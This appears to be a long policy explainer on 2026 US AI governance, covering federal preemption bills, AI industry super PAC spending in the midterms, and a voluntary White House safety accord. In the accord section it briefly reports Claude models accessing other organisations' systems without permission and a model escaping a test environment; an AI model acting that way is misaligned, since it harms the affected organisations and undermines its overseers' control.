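In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) dates the change in the administration's attitude to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cyberattacks. Until then, Bullock writes, officials had mostly dismissed such dangers and concentrated on preempting state safety laws.

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. Unlike the moratorium, it offered federal rules in exchange for preemption. States could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but could still regulate how people used the models. *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026), from Trahan's office, says large frontier developers would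 have to publish safety plans, report incidents and hire outside auditors. Private organisations licensed by the government would also judge whether a company's precautions were good enough, which goes further than the Illinois audits. The federal AI testing centre's budget would rise from $15 million a year to $100 million.

Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could help enforce the new federal version. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the text did not distinguish between federalizing a state law and preempting it. Either way, the states could not have made their rules stricter while the preemption lasted.

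Two days before the draft appeared, OpenAI proposed what it called "reverse federalism", in which Congress would turn recent and pending state laws into national ones. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that Altman met congressional leaders that same week. The draft clearly resembles OpenAI's proposal, but it was 269 pages long and people in Washington had been expecting it for some time, so any influence OpenAI had on it came earlier and in private. The draft also divided the work between Washington and the states much as Andreessen Horowitz had wanted, though the firm opposed the kind of duties the draft placed on developers.

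Safety groups disliked the exchange. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft turned the current floor on state AI legislation into a federal ceiling. His group had already been running advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state laws. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The White House, by contrast, was sceptical of any strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework for frontier safety that anyone had proposed, but that its sweeping preemption made it worse than nothing as written.

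### A narrower bill

In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, says states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers on transparency about catastrophic risk, audits or incident reports. States would keep their laws on privacy, child safety and almost everything else. The summary lists existing laws in California, New York and Illinois as the kind the clause is aimed at, despite the word "new".

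The bill is stricter in several ways than the state laws it would displace. Developers would have to report any theft of a frontier model's weights, whereas California's SB 53 requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, while California's limit is $1 million per violation. The secretary of commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk for up to 90 days, and could renew the order only after a new finding. The bill's main duties would also apply to companies with at least $50 million in revenue, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws, if they have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years.

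The changes won over some critics. The consumer group Public Knowledge now backs the bill because its preemption is narrower, according to a press release from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. But Carson's group, ARI, objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill still preempts state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

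### The Senate draft

Senators Cruz, Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) and John Thune (the Republican majority leader) were meanwhile negotiating their own bill. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that sources considered it the only safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* says that OpenAI was publicly and privately lobbying Congress to act, and that the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned of human extinction, largely motivated the bill.

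The senators never published the bill's text. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report, based on two Senate aides and others close to the talks, that the bill would have created a duty of care requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could have blocked the release of an unsafe model, and the company could have challenged that decision in federal court. The bill would also have overridden state AI laws. It was a much better offer to the public than the moratorium, and Cruz had a leading part in both.

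The senators disagreed about who should run the safety tests and how far the bill should go. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, described these disputes as signs of difficulty ahead. By 29 September the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

Anthropic may have contributed to the delay. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* relays a Punchbowl report that disagreements with the company put a nearly finished agreement on hold. Anthropic reportedly wanted the bill to require public disclosure of risks, which would have made the law stricter. It also reportedly objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to obtain injunctions. That objection is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's proposal in June that the government should be able to block dangerous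 models. The company might accept an order against one model after a specific finding but not an open-ended power, or it might support a power in public while resisting it in detail. The sources are anonymous, and a negotiator whose talks had failed would have a reason to blame someone outside them. If the sources are right, Anthropic was able to delay a bill that the Senate majority leader wanted.

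### Where matters stand in December 2026

On 19 November Trahan published a new outline of the FRONTIER Act that calls for "floor preemption", meaning the federal law would override state laws with weaker protections but leave stronger ones in place. The outline followed elections in which Democrats won control of both chambers from January (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*).

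| Proposal | State laws it would block | Federal duties in their place | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most AI laws, for ten years, later five | None | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| Defence bill, late 2025 | No agreed text | No agreed text | Left out |
| Executive order, December 2025 | None directly; lawsuits and funding threats | None | In force |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws on model development, for three years | Safety plans, incident reports, audits | Replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
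| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports | Similar duties, plus emergency orders | Introduced; under revision |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws; exact scope unpublished | Duty of care, power to block models | Stalled |
| FRONTIER Act outline, November 2026 | Only laws weaker than the federal one | Details under revision | Proposal for the next Congress |

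No federal statute overrides the states' AI safety laws. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that the current Congress does not pass by early January. Democrats will then control the agenda, but a Senate minority can still block most bills, and Congress would need two-thirds support in both chambers to override a Trump veto. A federal law that set only minimum standards would give companies much less than they have sought since 2025, because states could still pass stricter rules.

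A federal floor would require someone to decide which law is stronger, a problem Broadband Breakfast raises. New York's AI law sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's but lacks California's protections for whistleblowers. If a federal law were likewise stronger than a state law in some provisions and weaker in others, a court might have to compare them clause by clause, and the companies with the most lawyers would be well placed to dispute each clause.

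## What did AI industry money achieve in the 2026 US elections?

The Congress that takes office in January 2027 will have to decide whether federal law should override state AI laws. AI companies, executives and investors spent heavily to influence who was elected to it. Most of the money went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts AI super PACs' spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Some of that money came from people who want stricter AI laws, and supporters and opponents of stricter laws fought hardest over one seat in Manhattan.

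### A method borrowed from crypto

The largest AI group copied Fairshake, a super PAC that cryptocurrency companies used in the 2024 elections. Fairshake raised a very large fund, spent heavily against a few candidates who wanted to regulate crypto, and rewarded friendly candidates in both parties. *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026) lists three of the candidates Fairshake spent against, all of whom lost: Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio ($40 million), Katie Porter, who was running for the Senate ($10 million), and Representative Jamaal Bowman of New York ($2 million).

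Advertisements funded by the AI industry do not have to mention it. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes one that an AI super PAC ran before a Republican primary in Texas. It called the candidate, Chris Gober, a "MAGA warrior", and its closest reference to AI was a mention of technology investment that would "defeat China". Such advertisements look ordinary to voters, but other politicians know who paid for them and why.

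Congress passed a law on stablecoins, digital coins tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar, the year after Fairshake's first big election campaign. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) presents the law as a result of the $200 million Fairshake spent on that campaign. But the new president had also courted the crypto industry, so the spending was probably only one cause.

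### Who paid for the AI groups

Leading the Future began in August 2025 with about $100 million. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm has invested in OpenAI, gave $25 million each. CNBC also lists the investor Ron Conway, the AI search company Perplexity and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, as donors. The group wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. It supports Republicans through a super PAC called American Mission and Democrats through one called Think Big.

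Super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission, but Leading the Future's own fundraising totals are hard to match with its filings. In April 2026 the group said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Two months later, Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) put the figure at just over $75 million. The larger number probably includes pledges and money held by affiliates.

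Its rival, Public First, started a few months later. One of its leaders, Brad Carson, also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation. Public First wants stronger safeguards and opposes overriding state laws without adequate federal safeguards. Carson told CNBC that preemption would be natural if Congress passed a comprehensive law. The network has three super PACs and a nonprofit, Public First Action, which does not disclose its donors.

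Anthropic chose to disclose that it had given the nonprofit $20 million, on condition that none of it went to elections. But using Anthropic's money for public education lets the nonprofit spend more of its other donations on candidates. In the second quarter of 2026, the nonprofit passed nearly $10 million to the network's Democratic super PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The network campaigns for openness by AI companies, but it kept many of its own donors secret. The super PAC's filing would list the nonprofit but not the nonprofit's donors. Other gifts are public, including $1 million from Dario Amodei and more than $2 million from employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

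Michigan Public reports that Meta financed its own super PACs in Texas and California and backs another with Google. Because Meta itself is the donor, its role is easier to trace than that of a donor to a nonprofit. Spending at the state level suits a company that opposes new safety rules, since state legislatures have passed most of them. Jenkins (2026), in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, describes both camps spending on state races too. Federal totals such as the $79 million exclude that money.

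### The campaign against Alex Bores

In November 2025 Leading the Future announced that it would try to keep Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, out of Congress. Bores was running in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th district, in Manhattan. Democrats outnumber Republicans there by more than six to one, so the primary would effectively decide the seat.

Leading the Future supports the RAISE Act in its final form. CNBC reports that the group opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for the stricter version that Governor Hochul later weakened. In *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology association Chamber of Progress, says such spending is partly a signal to other politicians that they can expect to become targets if they lead a push for regulation without the industry's input. Public First wanted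 to show such legislators that they could count on support.

Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks spent $21.3 million on Bores. Leading the Future spent about $8.1 million of this against him, which leaves about $13.2 million from Public First in his favour. Published estimates of Public First's share range from about $12 million to $15 million. Other pro-regulation groups also helped Bores, including one funded by crypto billionaire Chris Larsen. Rogelberg puts total spending on that side at $19 million.

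| Who spent | Purpose | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | For Bores | $13.2 million |
| Other groups favouring AI regulation | For Bores | $5–6 million |
| Leading the Future | Against Bores | $8.1 million |
| Michael Bloomberg | For Micah Lasher | $10 million |

Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, in June 2026. PoliticsNY's *Micah Lasher wins NY-12 Democratic primary to succeed longtime Rep. Jerry Nadler* (2026) gives the unofficial result as 39.04 percent to 35.01 percent. More than twice as much AI money supported Bores as opposed him, so it can't simply have given the winner an advantage.

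Lasher had other advantages. He was the favourite, and Jerry Nadler, the retiring member and his former employer, endorsed him. City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) also lists Hochul among his supporters. Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York who had also employed Lasher, funded the super PAC supporting him, according to *Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic primary for Manhattan U.S. House seat* (Campbell and Wuthmann, 2026). Three other candidates shared about 24 percent of the vote, and nobody knows which of the top two their supporters would have chosen.

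Leading the Future's attack could still have decided the race. A four-point lead disappears if slightly more than 2% of voters switch from the leader to the runner-up, and $8.1 million of advertising might have persuaded that many. The attack might also have moved voters towards Bores. In Axios's *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that favours regulation, said that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks and that the backlash lifted him. But Bores also had more than $18 million of favourable advertising in those months, and most serious candidates become better known as a primary approaches, so the backlash probably explains only part of his rise.

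Leading the Future gained little from Lasher's win, whatever caused it. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and, unlike Bores, supports a moratorium on data centres. In his victory speech he told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* reports that Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, wrote that it wasn't crazy to argue that Leading the Future should have backed Bores.

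Public First lost its most expensive race. Carson called this "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", saying it showed how strong the AI safety movement's fundraising was. Kovacevich replied that "you only need to spin when you don't succeed." The movement's fundraising was strong in this race, where Carson's side spent far more than Leading the Future, but Axios found in July that safety groups were well behind the industry nationally.

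### November's results

Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress on 3 November (Hallas, 2026, *DNC chair says 'big tent' take in midterm sweep could fuel 2028*). The next day, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counted twelve competitive races with a declared winner in which AI or crypto super PACs had spent money. The side they backed had lost nine of them.

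That count and the $250 million both combine two industries. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) attributes $170 million of the total to crypto, which leaves about $80 million for AI, close to Stan's figure. Crypto and AI money are easy to confuse because Andreessen Horowitz is a major donor to both Fairshake and Leading the Future, and the groups spent on some of the same races (Duong, 2026). The combined figures also exaggerate how much AI money backed losing candidates. Of the $74.7 million the super PACs spent on the losing side of competitive races, more than $64 million was crypto money spent on the Ohio Senate race, which Sherrod Brown won, and roughly $7 million came from AI groups.

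AI groups spent money on nine of the twelve races. The table excludes crypto spending but includes what AI groups spent on the same seats in the primaries.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, $4.1–4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) | Lost |
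| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Lost |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | Lost |
| Kansas Senate | Alliance for a Better Future and others, $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R); Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost |
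| Colorado, 8th district | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R); Larsen's group, $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D) | Rutinel won |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Won |

Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group, and Guardrails Alliance is a group of technology workers and activists who want stricter regulation. The side backed by AI groups lost six of the nine races and won two. In the other race, in North Carolina, AI groups spent money on both sides. Groups that want more regulation won the clearest victory, in Colorado. Leading the Future had no clear victory in any of the nine.

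These general elections received only a small share of AI groups' spending. The two main networks had already spent $50.7 million in the primaries, about two-fifths of it on Bores. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats.

The strong national swing toward Democrats explains many of the losses. AI groups supported eight of the Republicans in the table, and seven of them lost. *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms* (Yglesias, 2026) cites an estimate that the country voted just over four points more Democratic than public polls had suggested. A group that backs Republicans in such a year will lose close races even if its advertisements work.

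Voters' dislike of data centres may also have lost some candidates votes. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline", and on election day voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, as Stan reports. Piper had argued in June that Fairshake's method works for crypto because few voters pay attention to crypto, and would fail for AI because people were beginning to care intensely about it. But the method also failed for crypto in November, when voters had no obvious new interest in the subject. Elon Musk had no more success with an estimated $474 million, six times what all the AI super PACs spent, according to The Fulcrum's *Elon Musk spent $474M trying to save Congress for Republicans* (2026). His money supported Republicans generally and is not part of the AI totals. A Democratic year explains why AI, crypto and Musk's money all failed,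 while hostility to AI explains only the first.

### Safe seats and win rates

After the November elections, a Fairshake spokesman claimed victory in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent. White separated the races by how close they were and found that Fairshake had won all 74 in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

Direct donations from AI companies and executives show a similar pattern. Tech Influence Watch's *Elections*, a page of the tracker White runs, lists 20 candidates who received such donations but no help from the super PACs it follows. Eight of them ran in November for seats that the Cook Political Report rated solid for their party, and all won. Of those in races rated as toss-ups or only leaning to one party, two had results by the time of the count, and both lost.

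A group can have a high win rate even if its money has no effect. Suppose it supports 90 candidates who each have a 98 percent chance of winning and 10 who each have a 50 percent chance. About 93 would be expected to win without any effect from its money. If the money raised the chances of the 10 candidates in close races to 60 percent, which would be a remarkable achievement, the expected number would rise to about 94, a difference nobody could detect in one election.

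By the end of June, 25 of the 26 Leading the Future-backed candidates whose primaries were over had won (96 percent), as had 10 of the 11 backed by Public First (91 percent). The two networks want different laws, so these rates can't both measure success at changing AI policy. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that AI groups mostly support incumbents, who nearly always win.

Leading the Future treated its early results as a reason to expand. Its strategist Zac Moffatt told Fox News that "recent success across other primaries" had let the group support more candidates who understood the need for a national framework. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Public First called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but most of the Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost.

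Donors may have good reasons to support a candidate who is certain to win, since the winner will vote on bills and may remember who helped. AI companies and executives gave $108,887 to the campaign of Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, and $104,300 to that of Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader. Both had safe seats. In North Carolina's Senate race, they gave $99,500 to Roy Cooper and $37,000 to his opponent, Michael Whatley. Many different people made these donations, and some preferred one party. But overall, the donations look better suited to maintaining good relations with whoever holds power than to influencing who wins.

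### The effect of a threat

A super PAC can threaten many politicians with money it can spend only once. If a senator drops a bill because a super PAC might otherwise spend $10 million against them, the super PAC has succeeded without spending anything, and its influence won't appear in any filing. When a super PAC does attack a politician, its threat may have failed. A list of races therefore leaves out the cases in which threats work best.

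It is uncertain whether Leading the Future's threat ever worked. Calvin, who opposes the group, told Politico that it had been "a genuinely frightening force" before the Bores race but no longer was. Someone familiar with the group's strategy told Politico anonymously that it was unlikely to attack another candidate on that scale. The threat did not silence everyone. In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia openly criticised AI super PACs and won a state Senate primary, according to Axios. Members of Congress also proposed several strict safety bills in the year after the group threatened Bores.

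Other legislators may have stayed quiet, and bills nobody introduced can't be counted. Hochul proposed weakening the RAISE Act only a month after Leading the Future announced its campaign against Bores. That timing is weak evidence that she acted out of fear, because industry groups had also lobbied her directly and she could use California's law as a ready-made alternative. Private messages in which legislators discuss what a super PAC might do to them would be better evidence.

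White argues that the crypto groups' power in Congress came largely from lawmakers' fear of them, and that the 2026 defeats have weakened it. The same is probably true of Leading the Future, but it still has just over $20 million, enough for two more campaigns as expensive as the one against Bores.

### Donations to the inauguration

Some of the industry's best-known political donations came after Donald Trump had won the November 2024 election, so they could not have affected the result. His inaugural committee accepted unlimited donations to pay for the celebrations, abandoning what Campaign Legal Center describes as an established tradition of limits. Altman gave $1 million personally, and Amazon, Google and Meta gave $1 million each. Such donors could hope to gain little beyond goodwill and access.

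Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter limits on political money, says the industry's spending on the new administration produced clear "returns" in influence over policy. The administration adopted many policies that AI companies wanted. Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day, but the Republican platform had promised this before anyone gave to the inauguration. The donations also did not protect Meta from an antitrust trial that April. Nothing on the public record shows that a donation changed a particular decision, though donations may have made it easier to get a meeting or a friendly hearing, which would rarely leave public evidence.

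### Power over the next Congress

The defeats show that AI industry spending could not offset a bad year for a candidate's party, and that attacking a supporter of AI regulation can bring even more money to the other side. They are much weaker evidence about the industry's influence on legislation, because the companies still have their lobbyists and technical knowledge, and many of the members they supported in safe seats will vote on AI bills.

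Leading the Future's main aim, a national standard that overrides state laws, has become harder to achieve. Trahan proposed letting states keep stricter laws two weeks after the elections. But the Democratic majority is enough to explain that change, and it would have existed even if AI super PACs had spent nothing. Steve Scalise, the Republican House majority leader in the old Congress, told CNBC that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do", so the idea also has powerful supporters who did not need AI money to adopt it. A deadlock would only partly suit Leading the Future, because the state laws it wants to replace would stay in force.

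Votes on preemption in the new Congress will provide better evidence of the money's influence than the election results. Researchers could compare members who received AI industry money with members of the same party, from similar districts, who received none. Even a large difference might only mean that the groups had chosen people who already agreed with them. A vote for preemption would be stronger evidence if the member had publicly opposed it before receiving the groups' support.

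## What happens when companies make promises in place of laws?

Congress has not passed an AI safety law, but the largest American developers have promised the government several times that they will take precautions. These promises are voluntary, and nobody can fine a company merely for breaking one. A promise can still affect the law by delaying it, supplying its first draft, or setting a standard that courts and regulators later enforce.

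Critics usually fear that companies' promises will delay legislation. Legislators often act on a technology after an accident or a scandal, while voters are paying attention, and a quick promise gives legislators a reason to wait. Voters may have lost interest by the time anyone can tell whether the companies kept the promise. But promises can also help legislators, who can copy them into a bill, because a company can hardly call a duty unworkable if it already claims to perform it.

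Companies' promises can sometimes be enforced without a new statute, though this is less well known. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads its customers, which a false public statement about safety might do. Judges deciding whether a company was careless also look at what the rest of its industry does. In *The T. J. Hooper*, a well-known American case from 1932, two coal barges sank in a gale while being towed by tugs that had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried radios then, but the court still held the tugs' owner liable, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Companies have good reason to care who writes an industry standard, because meeting it helps their defence, though it doesn't guarantee success, and falling below it helps the injured person's case.

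### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight commitments at the Biden White House. They promised, for example, to test models before release and to protect model weights from theft. Nine more companies joined later. The companies said the commitments would last until regulations covered much the same issues. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement and left only the companies' voluntary commitments.

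At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In a framework, a company sets out how it will look for severe dangers in its models, how much risk it considers intolerable and how it will stay below that level. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the intolerable level.

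### Did companies keep their word?

The best evidence comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which turned the eight commitments of 2023 into detailed criteria and scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent, with an average of a little over half. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores, all at least 60 percent. All six had signed in July 2023, while Apple joined a year later, so it had less time to comply.

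Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence, and companies have good reason to keep their defences private, since describing them could help thieves. The scores therefore measure openness as well as conduct. They also do not show how much the promises changed that conduct, because a company that had always tested its models got credit for continuing.

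The study attributes much of this uncertainty to the design of the commitments. Their wording was often too vague to show what a company had to do, and nobody was responsible for checking compliance or reporting the results to the public. A 2024 set of White House commitments on image-based sexual abuse avoided some of these mistakes.

### The White House accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new name for AI). *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the business signatories as Amodei, Zuckerberg, Huang, Musk, Google chief executive Sundar Pichai and OpenAI president Greg Brockman. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

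The accord fills one page, and webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes or paraphrases nearly all of it. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models "should" set up four layers of controls and audits. It had no dates, but on 3 December the White House announced deadlines it had agreed with the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines.

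| Layer | What the company promises | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and keep them from hacking other systems | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | 31 December 2026 |
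| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing |
| Independent committee of the board | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and see that the company fixes problems | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The clause on hacking responds to real events. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and that OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents.

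Audits under the accord, like Illinois's, check only whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company itself decides how they should operate. The deadlines make this slightly worse, because each company must hire its auditor a month before its own minimum standards are due. The auditor could use that month to criticise the draft standards, but the company would not have to change them.

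### Who wrote it

Zuckerberg drafted most of the pledge. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation between Zuckerberg and Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, who sat next to him at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the week before the signing. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) adds that Zuckerberg then talked to Huang and sent round a draft before the White House lunch, while Huang gathered support among the guests. Politico confirmed the story with five people familiar with the meeting, two of whom said that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text. All these sources are anonymous, and Meta declined to comment, but two news organisations reached the same account separately.

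The accord's wording fits that account. It begins from the belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which echoes Zuckerberg's reply to Amodei earlier that month. It does not include the power to block models, which Anthropic had asked for in June, or the mandatory federal testing that OpenAI wanted.

Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the lunch but did not sign. Both companies had made the 2023 commitments, so the new accord covers fewer of the leading developers than the old one. The text went from a dinner conversation to the president's signature in about a week, which left no time for public consultation.

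Trump also said he would consult the industry before choosing someone to oversee the agreement. He chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a task force that includes Vice President JD Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

### The bill that failed on the same day

While the executives were in Washington, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would require safety reviews. He sought unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Ted Cruz objected, according to Warner's office, as cited in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). Warner did not expect Congress to return until after the November elections.

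The bill might have failed even without the accord. Cruz had been negotiating a different safety bill, which gave him a reason to object whatever the companies signed. Requests for unanimous consent on contested bills also nearly always fail, and senators often make them to put an opponent's objection on record.

The accord is also a poor explanation for why Cruz's own talks failed, because the senators were already at odds roughly two weeks before Zuckerberg and Johnson spoke.

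The accord could do more to delay the next attempt at regulation. On the day of the signing, Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, read this as a sign that Sacks considered the job done.

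Clayton's task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to advise on how the government should handle AI. It commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Its deadline is in mid-February 2027, about six weeks after the new Congress takes office. Opponents of a safety bill will be able to ask their colleagues to wait for the task force, and then for the first audits, which have no deadline.

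### What promises do well

Speed is the best argument for the accord. The European Union took more than three years to write its AI Act, and Illinois will not require outside audits until January 2028. If the six companies keep to their dates, they will have auditors a year before that. The accord also includes companies that have resisted new rules, such as Meta, which refused to sign the EU's code of practice.

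Companies can also revise a promise without waiting for a legislature. The signatories agreed to meet regularly and update their standards as models improve. They know things about their systems that no official does, including exactly how a model got out of a test environment. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balances regulation with the freedom needed to innovate, including in safety.

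The same flexibility lets a company weaken its promise. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that allows it to relax some safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without similar ones. OpenAI can argue that holding back alone might only give the market to a less careful company. But the clause makes the promise least reliable when competition is fiercest, and a law that bound every developer would not have that weakness.

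Defenders also point out that the accord may lead to binding rules. Its signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called it "a start", although they probably disagree about what should follow it.

### What a promise without a penalty can achieve

TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) notes that the accord mentions no consequences for a company that breaks it. Companies also appear free to choose their own evaluators and to keep the findings private.

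The secrecy may matter more than the lack of a fine. Suppose, hypothetically, that skipping a safety test lets a company release a model a month early and earn an extra $200 million, but that it would lose $300 million in business if customers found out. If the chance of discovery is 30 percent, the expected loss is $90 million, so breaking the promise is profitable. If audits raised that chance to 80 percent, the expected loss would be $240 million, and the company would do better to run the test even though no law required it. Audits have this effect only if customers learn the results. If the results stay inside the company, the audit protects the public only to the extent that the board acts on it.

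The drafting can also be criticized. Zuckerberg told reporters that he wanted a text "that the whole industry could come to". An agreement that needs every signature tends to settle near what the least willing company will accept. The least willing of these six was probably Meta or Nvidia, whose chief executives led the work. Some of the steps also required little new effort from the signatories, since Rugaber and colleagues report that companies were already taking them in some form or had already promised them.

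Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, went further, saying only liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers could reduce the risks. Pascal may be right about what would be enough, but that is no reason to refuse an audit in the meantime. Congress probably would have passed nothing in 2026 anyway, and if so, the accord leaves the public slightly better off for now. That would change if the accord reduced support for the next safety bill by even a few votes.

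### How the safety framework became law

Publishing a safety framework is the clearest example of a promise that became a legal duty. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul promise, and Amazon, Meta and Microsoft followed around the time of the Paris summit. California, New York and Illinois now require the largest developers to publish one.

These laws improved on the promise by covering large developers that had promised nothing and by letting a state fine a company for breaking its own framework. But California and New York left out the hardest commitment the companies made in Seoul, which was not to release a model whose risks they could not reduce to a tolerable level. Most of those companies opposed or declined to support the bills that would have made that commitment law.

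Requiring companies to publish a framework was an easy first law because anyone can check whether they have done it. Companies that had already written one had little to lose, and they stood to gain if their competitors had to write one too. Legislators were also proposing much stricter rules, such as SB 1047's ban on dangerous releases, which made a duty to publish look moderate. Without that pressure, the frameworks might well have remained voluntary.

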